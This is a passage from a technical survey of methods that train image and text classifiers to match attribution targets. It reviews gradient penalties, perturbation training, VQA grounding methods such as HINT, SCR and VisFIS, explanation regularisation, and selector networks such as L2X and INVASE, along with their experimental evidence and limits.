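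Expected gradients would detect the shortcut in both functions. If half the training images have x = 1, the score of x is 10 when x = 1 and −10 when x = 0, because the average slope along the path is 20 and half the baselines differ from the image. Because 95% of the rise occurs within 18% of the path, a single random draw usually misses it, and the estimate depends on averaging over many steps. This score can still miss a shortcut that interacts with another feature. In the function 2a + b − 2ab, the shortcut b has a Shapley value of 0, and its expected-gradients score is also 0 if a and b always occur together in the training data.

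The general argument comes from *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020). Natural images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels would allow, so they lie on a low-dimensional surface inside the space of all possible images. A network's behaviour on the data determines its gradient along this surface, but not in directions that leave it. For example, if a corner pixel is black in every image, no training or test example shows how the network would respond if that pixel lit up. There are many more directions off the surface than along it, so most of a gradient map can take almost any values.

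Anders and colleagues make this precise for the gradient, for gradient times input and for a related method. They first rescale the maps so that no entry is too large. Then for any classifier and any desired map, there is another classifier that gives the same outputs on all the data and whose map differs from the desired one by a mean squared error of at most d/D, where d is the dimension of the data and D is the number of pixels in each image. The two classifiers have the same training, validation and test error, so comparing accuracy on ordinary test images cannot show whether a better-looking map came with a change in behaviour.

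The theorem shows that such classifiers exist, but training with a penalty may not find one. Decoy MNIST has only ten shades in training, so a staircase-shaped function of the shade could be flat at all ten and still identify the digit. Yet the penalty restored normal accuracy there, probably because the network could learn the digit's shape more easily than it could build ten flat steps while keeping its weights small.

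Smoothness limits how much a function can change between points where its slope is zero. If the slope is zero at x = 0 and x = 1, and never changes faster than at a rate C, the function can rise by at most C/4 between them. The rise of 20 in the example therefore requires a C of at least 80. A designer who keeps the function smooth enough can trust the penalty, but a very smooth network may be less able to learn the real task.

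### Perturbing the irrelevant pixels

In *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) start from the drawback of that smoothness. They study a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits curves whose smoothness depends on a length scale, the distance over which a curve can change appreciably. They prove that if one of its two inputs is a shortcut, and the slope along that input is zero at every training point, changing the shortcut still changes the prediction by at least an amount proportional to the size of the change. That amount is small only if the length scale is large, which makes the function very smooth.

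Their alternative is to change the marked pixels during training and require the network to keep giving the right answer:

L = loss on the image + α × the largest loss when the marked pixels change by up to κ

For this kind of training, there is a proven upper limit on how much the prediction can change. The limit is proportional to the largest distance, along the shortcut, from any possible input to the nearest one on which the network does well. Better training can reduce this distance without making the whole function smoother.

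In the flat-logit example, a network that kept the shortcut would incur a loss of about 10 when x changes from 0 to 1 and the label stays the same. But κ has to be large enough. Perturbations of up to 0.1 would miss the shortcut, just as the gradient does, because the logit at x = 0.1 is still almost exactly −10.

Finding the worst perturbation exactly is too hard for most networks, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations. The first averages the loss over random noise. The second uses projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard adversarial training technique, to search for a bad perturbation with repeated gradient steps. The third, interval bound propagation (IBP), passes a range of possible values for each pixel through the network to get a guaranteed upper limit on the loss, but it works poorly for large networks.

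They tested the methods on four datasets:

- Their version of Decoy MNIST puts a digit next to a coloured decoy that fills the other half of the image, and the two halves swap places at random. The decoys in the test images indicate a wrong digit.
- The plant images show leaves that are healthy or diseased, photographed on a nutrient solution that networks tend to use as a cue. In the test images, a constant value replaces the background.
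- The ISIC images are the skin lesions with coloured patches.
- Salient ImageNet contains photographs in which people approved masks of irrelevant regions. Heo and colleagues used six classes with about 600 images.

The table gives the percent accuracy for the worst-performing group in each of the first three datasets. The groups are the classes, except in ISIC, where benign images with and without patches form separate groups. The last column is a score from 0 to 100 for how much more sensitive the network is to noise in the relevant region than in the irrelevant one.

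| Method | Decoy MNIST | Plants | ISIC | Salient ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 | 47.9 |
| Gradient penalty | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 | 52.5 |
| CDEP | 10.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 | – |
| Random noise | 19.5 | 64.5 | 55.2 | – |
| PGD | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 | 58.7 |
| IBP | 47.6 | 73.8 | 64.2 | – |
| PGD and gradient penalty | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| IBP and gradient penalty | 95.0 | 80.1 | 65.2 | – |

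Searching for harmful perturbations with projected gradient descent (PGD) did better than penalising gradients on all four datasets. On Salient ImageNet, overall accuracy fell from 96.4% to 88.3% with the gradient penalty, but only to 93.8% with PGD. On Decoy MNIST, combining the two methods did much better than using either alone.

To find out why, Heo and colleagues examined the gradients of the networks trained on Decoy MNIST. The typical gradient on the decoy was 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with IBP, almost 3,000 times as large. But the ratio of the decoy's gradient to the digit's was 0.26 with the penalty and only 0.05 with IBP. The penalty had reduced the gradients on the whole image, including the digit. A network trained this way can therefore score much better than another on the measure in its loss and still depend more on the shortcut, relative to the pixels it should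 use.

They attribute the remaining weakness of perturbations to the number of irrelevant pixels. Suppose D irrelevant inputs each equal the label, and one relevant input equals the label plus noise of variance 1/K. Training a linear model with random noise on the irrelevant inputs gives each irrelevant input a weight of 1/(D + K) and the relevant input a weight of K/(D + K). With K = 10 and 392 irrelevant pixels, half of a 28 by 28 image, the relevant input gets a weight of only 0.025. The model relies on each irrelevant pixel so little, and on so many of them, that the noise added to them averages out.

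Gradient penalties have the same problem as perturbations. In a linear model with squared error, adding random noise to the irrelevant inputs raises the expected loss by the sum of their squared weights multiplied by the noise variance. A gradient penalty adds the same sum multiplied by λ₁. Both methods need a larger multiplier when the shortcut covers more pixels. In this example, raising the multiplier from 1 to 1,000 would give the relevant input a weight of 0.96.

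The ISIC gains are less impressive than they look in the table. With ordinary training, the network recognised 79.6% of cancerous images and 55.9% of benign images without a patch. With the gradient penalty, the figures were 63.2% and 67.1%. Cancerous images never have patches, so the average of the two figures measures how well a network does when no patch is present. That average fell from 67.8% to 65.2%. The penalised network may simply have called more lesions benign. PGD with a gradient penalty had the best average of any method, 70.0%, but it also missed more cancers than ordinary training.

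Another remedy keeps the scores as the target but makes them more reliable. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) argues that earlier methods optimise an unreliable signal because they do not require the explanations to be robust. It adds this requirement to training.

### Four objectives on the same shortcuts

Most of these experiments use one kind of shortcut per dataset, which makes it hard to tell whether a result depends on the method or on the cue. Dembinsky and colleagues built a dataset called cFMNIST to separate the two. Each image shows an item of clothing from Fashion-MNIST on a photograph from CIFAR-10, and the network has to name the item. The exact outline of the item serves as the rationale. Besides a clean version, there are three versions with a shortcut:

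- **Patch:** a coloured square in the upper-left corner
- **Background:** the subject of the background photograph
- **Colour:** a tint over the whole image

The shortcut matches the item's class in 50, 80 or 95% of the 20,000 training images. One test set has the same correlation. In another, the shortcut is random, so it matches the class one time in ten.

They compared four additional losses from VisFIS, a method for answering questions about images. Below, f is the network, M is the outline mask, and ξ is the map of absolute gradients for the correct class, scaled to sum to 1.

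| Objective | Added loss | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | classification loss of f on the item alone | The network also learns from images in which an average colour replaces everything outside the item |
| Uncertainty | distance of f from equal probabilities, with the item covered | The network should not favour any class when the item is missing |
| Invariance | sum of ξ outside M | Gradients outside the item should be small relative to those inside |
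| Alignment | 1 − cosine similarity of ξ and M | The gradient map should have the same shape as the item |

Sufficiency and Uncertainty use the outline to create new training images, while Invariance and Alignment act on the attribution map. Because the map's values add up to a fixed total, a network can't satisfy Invariance by shrinking all its gradients, though it could satisfy the original gradient penalty that way.

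Dembinsky and colleagues trained a ResNet18 from scratch and fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, with five values of λ and five random starts for each. Sufficiency improved behaviour the most, raising accuracy with random shortcuts by up to 4.8 percentage points on average, compared with at most 1.6 points for Invariance and Alignment. But Invariance and Alignment raised the share of attribution inside the item much more than Sufficiency did, by up to 14 points on average.

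The gains depended on the type and strength of the shortcut. When the training data had no shortcut, or only a weak correlation, none of the objectives helped much. Sufficiency worked best for patches and for backgrounds with a 95% correlation, where masking removes the cue and leaves the item intact. A tint also covers the item, so Sufficiency lost much of its advantage there, and Invariance and Alignment became more competitive. Uncertainty rarely helped. Several networks that improved on random shortcuts became less accurate when the shortcut still matched the label, as expected if they had stopped relying on it.

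To measure reliance more directly, they showed the trained networks the item alone and the shortcut alone. Sufficiency again shifted reliance towards the item most consistently. But this test favours Sufficiency because it uses the same kind of image as the added training loss, an item on an average-coloured background, so the accuracy with random shortcuts is better evidence.

Sufficiency teaches the network to recognise an item when the shortcut is absent, but doesn't require it to ignore a shortcut that is present. A network that accepts either the item or the patch as evidence would satisfy this requirement, but could still be wrong when the two indicate different labels. This may be one reason why the gains were modest. Heo and colleagues' method addresses this case directly by changing the shortcut while keeping the label.

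Part of the improvement in the maps was specific to the score used in training. Invariance and Alignment also made the maps from two other gradient-based methods, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, concentrate on the item. The effect was weaker and less consistent for occlusion and for two methods that fit a simple model to the network's outputs under masking. Because these three methods measure how the output changes when parts of the image are hidden, the weaker effect suggests that training changed the gradients more than the network's behaviour.

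Dembinsky and colleagues also tested faithfulness by removing pixels in order of their scores. If a map is faithful, the prediction should change quickly when the highest-scoring pixels are removed first and slowly when the lowest-scoring ones are. Invariance and Alignment improved this measure in some cases, mainly for gradient-based maps of the ResNet. Sufficiency often made it worse. When the background correlation was 95%, Sufficiency raised accuracy and shifted reliance towards the item, but faithfulness fell for all six attribution methods.

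Faithfulness can fall even when training works. A network that relies on a patch can have a very faithful map, because the map highlights the patch and covering the patch changes the answer. When Dembinsky and colleagues combined all four objectives on strong patch shortcuts, the ResNet became more accurate with random shortcuts and relied more on the item, and its maps also moved to the item, but faithfulness fell. They attribute the drop to the maps having moved further than the network's behaviour, so that the maps no longer showed how sensitive the network still was to other pixels. They see this as an instance of Goodhart's law.

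The evidence against attribution constraints has limits. The images are synthetic, and plain gradients were the only attribution score used in training. The Invariance loss was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the classification loss, especially for the transformer, whereas Ross and colleagues recommend making the two about equal. Dembinsky and colleagues reply that even small values of λ changed the maps and that the effect then levelled off. Dembinsky and colleagues also chose λ for each objective by its accuracy on the test images with random shortcuts, so the reported gains are probably somewhat overstated for all four objectives. A designer without such images would need another way to choose λ.

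An attribution constraint can work well when its target comes from the process that produced the data. For example, the target map for a network that locates crack tips in images of materials came from the physical stress field around the crack instead of an outline drawn by a person.

### Guidance with bounding boxes

The evidence from ordinary photographs is more favourable. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, used PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, two large collections of photographs that often contain several kinds of object. They used bounding boxes because outlining every object exactly takes a lot of work. A box also includes some background, so a loss that favours equal attribution everywhere inside it would reward the network for using that background.

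Their Energy loss avoids this by considering only the share of positive attribution that falls inside the boxes:

L_loc = −(positive attribution inside the boxes) / (all positive attribution)

The attribution can then be concentrated in any part of the box. If 80 of 100 units of attribution are inside, the loss is −0.8, whether they cover the whole box or only a bird's head. As with Invariance, shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't change the loss. For images with several kinds of object, Rao and colleagues choose one class at random at each step, which keeps the extra computation small.

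They compared this loss with three earlier ones, including a version of Ross and colleagues' penalty, using several kinds of attribution at different layers. The Energy loss made networks focus on the objects even though the boxes also contained background, and it tolerated inaccurate boxes. Guidance still worked when only 1% of the training images had boxes. However, much of this evidence concerns the attribution maps, and one measure of success, the share of attribution inside the box, is also the training target.

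Attributions from B-cos networks are more closely connected to the classifier's behaviour than gradient maps are. A B-cos network computes each output as a weighted sum of the pixels, with weights that depend on the image, so multiplying each pixel by its weight gives contributions that add up exactly to the output. But the weights can change when the pixels change, so a small contribution does not guarantee that replacing those pixels would have little effect.

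Rao and colleagues tested guidance on Waterbirds-100, a synthetic dataset in which every land bird in the training and validation images appears on land and every water bird on water. In the test images, both kinds of bird are equally likely to appear on either background. Guidance with a small number of boxes improved accuracy on these images. An attribution constraint can therefore reduce reliance on the background even when it matches the bird type in every training image, a harder condition than the 95% correlation in cFMNIST. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why guidance was more successful here. Rao and colleagues started from networks trained on ImageNet, which had probably learned to recognise birds before being trained on the misleading backgrounds.

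## Training on human attention maps and marked words

Adding an attribution loss can change what a model learns even if the target pattern is meaningless, so a gain over ordinary training doesn't show that the human annotations caused it. Researchers can test this by repeating the training with random annotations, or by checking whether the training changed attribution scores other than the one in the loss. They have used the first check mainly on models that answer questions about photographs, and the second on text classifiers.

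### A test with shifted answers

In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a written question. It can often guess the answer from the question alone, because some answers are much more common than others. The VQA-CP ("changing priors") test makes guessing harder by rearranging the questions of an ordinary dataset so that the common answers differ between training and testing. In its second version, VQA-CPv2, "no" is more common than "yes" in training and less common in the test. UpDn, a standard model that represents an image as a list of detected regions, reaches 84.0% accuracy on the training questions and only 40.1% on the test questions.

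Two methods from 2019, HINT and SCR, try to make such models use the right parts of the image. Both score region i by its effect on the probability of answer a:

S(a, vᵢ) = Σₖ ∂P(a | image, question) / ∂vᵢₖ

where vᵢ is the vector that describes the region and k runs over its entries. The score is the rate at which the probability changes when every entry of the vector rises by the same amount. Few real changes to an image would have that effect, so the score may be a poor guide to what the model uses.

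HINT ("Human Importance Aware Network Tuning") takes its target from maps of where people looked, which researchers made by blurring images and recording which parts people sharpened with a mouse to answer questions about them. HINT's loss penalises the model when its attribution scores rank two regions in a different order from the human map. SCR ("Self-Critical Reasoning") only divides the regions into influential and non-influential ones, and can do so from people's written explanations. It penalises the model if a non-influential region has a higher score for the correct answer than an influential one, or if the region that most supports the correct answer supports a wrong answer even more. Both methods raised test accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points.

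### Irrelevant and random maps

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with three kinds of useless map. In the irrelevant maps, a region with human importance score s got 1 − s. In the fixed random maps, every region got a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The variable random maps were the same, except that the numbers were redrawn on every pass through the data. The table gives percent accuracy on VQA-CPv2, averaged over five runs.

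| Maps used in training | HINT, test | SCR, test | HINT, training | SCR, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 73.9 | 75.9 |
| Irrelevant | 48.0 | 49.2 | 71.2 | 75.7 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 72.0 | 70.0 |
| Random, variable | 48.1 | 49.2 | 71.9 | 69.6 |

The choice of map changed the result by at most 0.2 points, out of a total gain of 8 or 9, and significance tests found no difference between the maps for either method. The tests don't prove that the maps are equally effective, but a difference this small means the human maps were not the source of the overall gain.

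Shrestha and colleagues attribute the improvement to regularisation, which is anything in training that stops a model from fitting its data too closely. All the variants lowered training accuracy by at least 8 points. A model that fits the training questions less closely is also less biased towards answering "no", which helps on a test where "yes" is more common. Consistent with this explanation, HINT raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, but on questions about numbers only from 12.0% to 13.8%. On VQAv2, a dataset without shifted answers, both methods lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

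To test the explanation directly, they replaced the maps with a loss that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, including the correct one:

L = BCE(P, correct answer) + λ · BCE(P, 0)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard classification loss, and P is the list of scores for all possible answers. This loss has nothing to do with the image, yet applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data gave 48.9% test accuracy.

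The human annotation may still have had some effect that does not show in the overall accuracies. With SCR, random maps did better than human ones on yes/no questions (74.7% against 70.3%) but worse on open-ended "other" questions (45.1% against 48.0%). The significance tests pooled all question types, so they would not have revealed opposite effects on different types.

The training also left the models' scores far from the human maps they were meant to match. With HINT, the rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 for a perfect match, rose from 0.01 to only 0.10. In 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's, the highest-scoring region was not among the three that people considered most relevant. The controls show where these gains came from, but they can't show what would happen if a model matched the maps.

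Accuracy on VQA-CP is a poor measure of whether a model uses the relevant part of the image. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, checked each question for both a correct answer and reliance on the relevant objects. On VQA-CPv2, UpDn answered 36% of the questions correctly without relying on those objects and 14% correctly while relying on them. For LXMERT, a larger model, the figures were 40% and 11%. They argue that in an ideal test, a model would answer almost no questions correctly without relying on the relevant objects. On VQA-CP, a method can improve either accuracy or the use of the image without improving the other.

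### VisFIS and faithful explanations

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, replied with a method that does depend on the annotation. It adds all four of the losses that Dembinsky and colleagues later tested separately on images of clothing: Sufficiency, Uncertainty, Invariance and Alignment. Ying and colleagues used three datasets:

- CLEVR-XAI has computer-generated scenes, with exact outlines of the relevant objects.
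- GQA has photographs, with questions that a program generated from a list of the objects in each one.
- VQA-HAT has photographs with the human attention maps described above. They tested only its "other" questions, which avoids the easy gains on yes/no questions.

The table gives UpDn's percent accuracy on test questions with shifted answers.

| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
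| No guidance | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| HINT | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS with random annotations | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

HINT and SCR made little difference here, as one would expect if their earlier gains came mostly from yes/no questions. VisFIS improved accuracy on all three datasets, but only with the real annotations. Its gain was smaller with LXMERT on CLEVR-XAI, where accuracy rose from 73.8% to 74.8%.

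However, random annotations can make the model worse, so this comparison exaggerates how much the real ones help. Sufficiency trains the model on images that keep only the annotated objects. If the annotations are random, the objects needed for the answer are often missing, but the model is still trained to give the right answer, so it learns to guess from the question. A fairer control, which hides a different random set of objects each time, reached 39.1% on CLEVR-XAI. Sufficiency alone reached 40.9% with real annotations, and the full method reached 43.8%.

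Ying and colleagues tested each of the four losses by giving it random annotations while the other three used real ones. On CLEVR-XAI, accuracy fell to 36.7% with random annotations for Sufficiency, 41.9% for Uncertainty and 39.6% for Alignment. With random annotations for Invariance, it was 44.2%, slightly higher than with real ones. Invariance penalises high attribution scores on irrelevant objects, so any contribution it made didn't depend on correctly identifying those objects.

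The evidence for Alignment is better. Used alone, it raised accuracy from 36.8% to 41.6%, the largest gain from any single loss. Sufficiency and Uncertainty, which don't use attribution scores, together reached 41.5%. Adding the two attribution losses, Alignment and Invariance, raised accuracy by another 2.2 points, so most of the improvement was possible without them.

Ying and colleagues also examined when agreement with human annotations accompanies correct answers. Across whole models, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19. They then grouped 4 million individual predictions on CLEVR-XAI by the faithfulness of their attribution scores. They measured faithfulness with comprehensiveness, which removes the highest-scoring inputs, and a companion measure, which keeps only those inputs and checks whether the model is still as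 confident.

For the most faithful scores, plausibility (how closely the scores matched the annotation) was strongly related to accuracy. The model was right about 90% of the time when plausibility was as high as possible and about 12.5% of the time when it was lowest. For unfaithful scores, plausibility and accuracy were almost unrelated.

Ying and colleagues conclude that guidance improves accuracy by making faithful explanations more plausible. They acknowledge that the correlations need not be causal. Easy questions could produce the same pattern, because a model may find the right object and answer correctly with or without guidance.

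Their other results also complicate this conclusion. They measured plausibility by hiding all the objects except one and recording the output. VisFIS lowered plausibility from a rank correlation of 0.29 without guidance to 0.23, while alignment alone raised it to 0.37. The alignment loss used expected gradients, so in this case guidance did change a score that was not in the loss. But the most accurate model was not the most plausible one. Accuracy on ordinary test questions correlated with accuracy on shifted ones at 0.86, and adding plausibility and faithfulness did not improve the prediction. A designer therefore can't use plausibility to choose the model that will perform best on new data.

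### When the relevant object is missing from the input

HINT and SCR may have failed partly because of bad training data. UpDn's only visual input is the set of objects found by a detector, and the usual way to turn an annotation into a target is to assign high importance to any detected object roughly where the annotation is. If the detector has mistaken a cow for a rock, the loss trains the model to rely on a rock when answering a question about a cow.

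Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, found that object detectors commonly miss or misidentify the objects relevant to a question. In their GQA experiments, the detector correctly identified all the relevant objects for only 30% of the training questions. An average of 5.4 detected objects per question matched a relevant object by location, but only 2.6 also matched by name and attributes. Reich and Schultz described each object by its name, attributes and position, so they could correct the mistakes and add the missing objects to the training inputs. They left the test inputs as the detector had produced them.

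The table gives UpDn's percent accuracy on questions with shifted answers, counting only those for which the detector had found everything relevant.

| Guidance | Original training inputs | Corrected training inputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 62.5 |
| HINT | 54.8 | 64.2 |
| SCR | 56.1 | 64.3 |
| Aligning attention weights | 55.3 | 66.2 |
| VisFIS | 57.6 | 68.8 |

Correcting the inputs helped even without guidance, and it also made guidance more useful. The gain from VisFIS grew from 1.7 to 6.3 points, and HINT went from a loss of 1.1 points to a gain of 1.6. So methods like HINT may work, but random maps would be needed to rule out regularisation here too. Comparing two ways of matching objects, both with corrected inputs, provides a partial control. Matching by name as well as location beat matching by location alone by 2.4 points for VisFIS but by less than 1 for HINT and SCR, so there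 is little evidence that HINT and SCR benefit from more accurate targets.

The evidence is weaker for real human attention. GQA's annotations come from the program that generated its questions. VQA-HAT has human attention maps, but correcting the inputs there gave no consistent benefit, and better use of the relevant objects did not reliably raise accuracy. Reich and Schultz point out that VQA-HAT is harder for their method because its questions often require common sense and its images have labels for only 80 kinds of object. HINT lowered LXMERT's accuracy even on GQA with corrected inputs.

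### Local and global guidance in text classifiers

For text classifiers, annotators mark the words that justify a label, and the added loss compares their marks with the classifier's attribution scores. Models trained this way often do better on text from new sources. The usual explanation is that they learned to rely on the marked words, but earlier studies mostly checked this with the same attribution score used in the loss. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) checked it with other scores in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*.

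They distinguish two kinds of attribution technique. A local technique looks at a single layer of the network. Their example is attention in the top layer. Each layer of a language model computes a new vector for every position in the text by mixing the vectors from the layer below, and the attention weights are the proportions of the mix. A global technique follows information through all or most of the network. They guided models with two of these. One is gradient times input, and the other is attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of all the layers:

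R = Âᴸ · … · Â², Â¹ in turn, with Âˡ = ½Aˡ + ½I

Here Aˡ holds the attention weights of layer l. The identity matrix I accounts for the part of each vector that passes through the layer unchanged.

They also compare two ways to train. The joint set-up minimises the usual sum of the classification loss and λ times the explanation loss. The constrained set-up minimises the classification loss while keeping the explanation loss below a limit b. To choose b, they first trained a model on the explanation loss alone to find how low that loss could go.

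The researchers trained BigBird-RoBERTa-base to classify reviews as positive or negative. They used 6,920 short passages from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST-2), marked words in them using a heuristic, and repeated each experiment with 15 random starts. They then tested the classifier on four datasets from other sources: longer film reviews with marked words, IMDB film reviews, Amazon reviews of films and television, and Yelp reviews of businesses.

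The table shows two measures of plausibility on held-out SST-2 passages. Each is an AUC in percent for ranking marked words above unmarked ones, so 50 is chance. The first uses the same attribution score as the training loss. The second uses DecompX, a global technique that was never in the loss and was among the most faithful in the paper's tests. The last two columns give F1, a measure of classification accuracy, and the final column is an average over the four other datasets.

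| Training | Guided score, before → after | DecompX | F1, SST-2 test | F1, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | 57.5 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Joint, top-layer attention | 35.6 → 78.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Joint, rollout | 27.9 → 28.7 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 90.9 |
| Joint, gradient times input | 50.7 → 53.8 | 57.6 | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Constrained, top-layer attention | 35.6 → 87.6 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
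| Constrained, rollout | 27.9 → 89.1 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 88.1 |
| Constrained, gradient times input | 50.7 → 81.5 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 82.0 |

Guiding top-layer attention made the attention scores much more plausible but left the plausibility of DecompX almost unchanged, even in the constrained set-up. Ferreira and colleagues measured plausibility layer by layer and found that only the top layer had changed. But the plausibility of ALTI, another global technique, rose from 59.0 to 64.5 with joint training and to 68.3 with the constraint. ALTI combines information from all the layers, so part of this rise may come from the top layer, whose attention was in the loss.

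Joint training with either global technique hardly changed any score. Researchers usually choose λ by classification performance, which favours models little affected by the explanation loss. When Ferreira and colleagues raised λ as high as 100, the explanation loss fell to its lower limit, but the classification loss rose. Only the constrained set-up with a global technique changed the other scores substantially, and those models were worse at classifying reviews from every source.

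The joint models therefore did slightly better on new sources without clearly relying more on the marked words. Much of the gain came from fewer bad runs. On the longer film reviews, for instance, guiding attention raised the average F1 from 91.0 to 93.1 and reduced the standard deviation from 4.4 to 2.4. This looks like the regularisation that Shrestha and colleagues found, and training on randomly marked words would be a good test of that. Among the trained models, neither plausibility nor accuracy on SST-2 predicted which would do best on new sources.

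### How a classifier can satisfy a local score

Top-layer attention scores positions in the text, but the vector at each position already contains information from other words. Suppose a review is "Smith dazzles" and the annotator marks "dazzles", but the classifier has learned that films with Smith get good reviews. In the first layer, the position of "dazzles" gives 90% of its attention to "Smith" and 10% to itself. In the second layer, which is the top one, the position that the classifier reads its answer from gives all its attention to "dazzles". The top-layer scores are then 1 for "dazzles" and 0 for "Smith", which matches the annotation, but the classifier can still rely on the actor's name.

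Rollout would show at least part of this. It averages the first layer's attention with the part of the vector that stays in place, so the "dazzles" position gets 55% of its content from "dazzles" and 45% from "Smith". If the answer position takes nothing from either word in the first layer, rollout splits the credit between them in the same proportion. Training then has to reduce the first layer's attention to "Smith" too in order to lower the loss.

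The rollout score at each layer depends on the score at the layer below, so the gradient of a loss on rollout scores acts directly on the attention weights of every layer. A loss on top-layer attention affects the lower layers only through the vectors they pass upwards, so it can fall without any change in how those layers mix words.

Global guidance makes it harder to satisfy the loss this way, but it doesn't explain why accuracy fell. The drop may be partly due to the target, which for attention scores gives every marked word an equal share of the credit and every other word none. A classifier can't meet this target without losing something useful if it needs an unmarked word for context or if one marked word is more informative than another. The constrained set-up also pushes the match close to its limit, so a moderate increase in reliance on the marked words might do less harm.

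Ferreira and colleagues inferred what the guided models relied on from other attribution scores instead of deleting words from the models' inputs. They tested the faithfulness of those scores on the unguided classifier, and DecompX could have become less accurate after training. They also studied only one model on one task, SST-2, where the model already reached an F1 of 94 and there was no planted shortcut. Marked words might help more when a classifier has learned a strong shortcut, as with the grey squares in Decoy MNIST.

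### Attribution priors from a larger model

Some recent work takes the target scores, called attribution priors, from a large language model instead of human annotators. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) uses them to train small classifiers such as BERT. The paper first examines priors from LIME and SHAP, which estimate how important words are by masking them and running the model again. On Banking77, a dataset of customer requests to a bank, the two methods had a correlation of 0.8, and both gave high scores to words that several similar classes share. For example, "alarm" is important both in requests to set an alarm and in requests to check one, so highlighting it doesn't help a classifier tell the two apart, but highlighting "check" would.

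The proposed method, Class-Aware Attribution Prior (CAP), gives the language model the full list of classes along with the text. It masks random sets of words and records the probability pᵢ of the correct class under each mask mᵢ, where an entry of 1 means that the word is present. It then fits one score per word:

α = argmin Σ (zᵢ − α · mᵢ)² + λ‖α‖², with zᵢ = −1 / log pᵢ

The last step combines these scores with LIME scores and with integrated gradients from a model in the same family as the small classifier. The classifier then minimizes a joint loss that includes the squared difference between this combined prior and its own integrated gradients.

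The formula for zᵢ can give a lot of weight to tiny changes in probability. If masking changes the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, zᵢ falls by about 9, but if it changes from 0.999 to 0.99, zᵢ falls by about 900. The paper uses this formula because class names with several tokens can have extremely small probabilities. But when the language model is nearly certain, the scores may mostly reflect changes that make no practical difference to its answer.

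*Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* reports better accuracy, interpretability and resistance to adversarial changes, with full training data and with a few examples per class. These gains could come from real information about which words distinguish the classes, since the language model has knowledge that the small classifier lacks, or from regularisation, which often helps when there are few examples. Training on scores shuffled among the words of each text would separate these explanations, because shuffling keeps the values but removes the information about which words matter.

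Integrated gradients is a global technique, so a classifier can't satisfy this loss by changing only its top layer. But the loss is joint, and Ferreira and colleagues found that global guidance barely changed even the guided score in joint training. A convincing test would therefore use a different attribution method to measure agreement with the prior, then mask the words the prior ranks highest to see whether the small classifier depends on them more than before.

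## Training a second network to select the important inputs

Human annotations are expensive, and methods like LIME and SHAP need thousands of model runs to explain one example. A network can instead learn to select the few words or pixels that matter in a single pass. It learns this without labels for which inputs are important, by getting a reward when a second network can predict the answer from the selected inputs alone. The selection can differ from one example to the next, unlike a selection of variables for a whole dataset.

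### One objective for two networks

*Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song et al., 2018) introduced an early version of this approach, called L2X. A selector network reads the whole input x and gives every unit a weight. It uses these weights to sample a mask s, with a 1 for each unit kept and a 0 for each unit hidden. A predictor network then receives the input with the hidden units set to zero and outputs a probability for each class. Training adjusts both networks together to make the correct class more probable.

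L2X keeps at most a fixed number of units, k. INVASE, the method of Yoon et al. (2019), lets the number vary between examples and charges a penalty λ for each unit kept. Both networks are trained to maximise

average of [ log q(y | x with mask s) − λ · |s| ]

where q is the predictor's probability for the answer y, and |s| is the number of units in the selection. L2X has no penalty term because k already limits |s|. A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so L2X trains with soft masks whose entries can lie between 0 and 1. INVASE flips a weighted coin for each unit and estimates the gradient from the results. A third network, which sees the whole input, makes these estimates less noisy without changing the objective. Similar training can also learn a mask over the components of a language model.

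The early results looked good. Chen and colleagues had L2X choose ten words from each of a set of film reviews, which averaged 231 words. A classifier that saw only those ten words gave the same verdict as it did on the full review more than 90% of the time. People who saw only the ten words agreed with the classifier on 84.4% of reviews, slightly more than people who read the full reviews (83.3%). However, the 84.4% figure leaves out reviews whose selected words seemed neutral.

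### How a selection can give away the answer

Suppose images belong to two equally common classes, and the two top corner pixels are the same grey in every image, so they carry no information about the class. The selector receives the whole image, so it can infer the class and then keep only the left corner for class 0 and only the right corner for class 1. The predictor learns to identify the class from which corner is visible, and is right every time. Its average log probability for the correct class is 0, the highest possible. A predictor that always received both corners could do no better than assign each class probability ½, for an average of ln ½ ≈ −0.69.

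The penalty favors this code over real evidence. If the class is the XOR of two other pixels, giving the predictor those two pixels also allows perfect predictions, but the penalty is 2λ per image. With the code, the penalty is only λ, or λ/2 on average if the selector keeps nothing for class 0.

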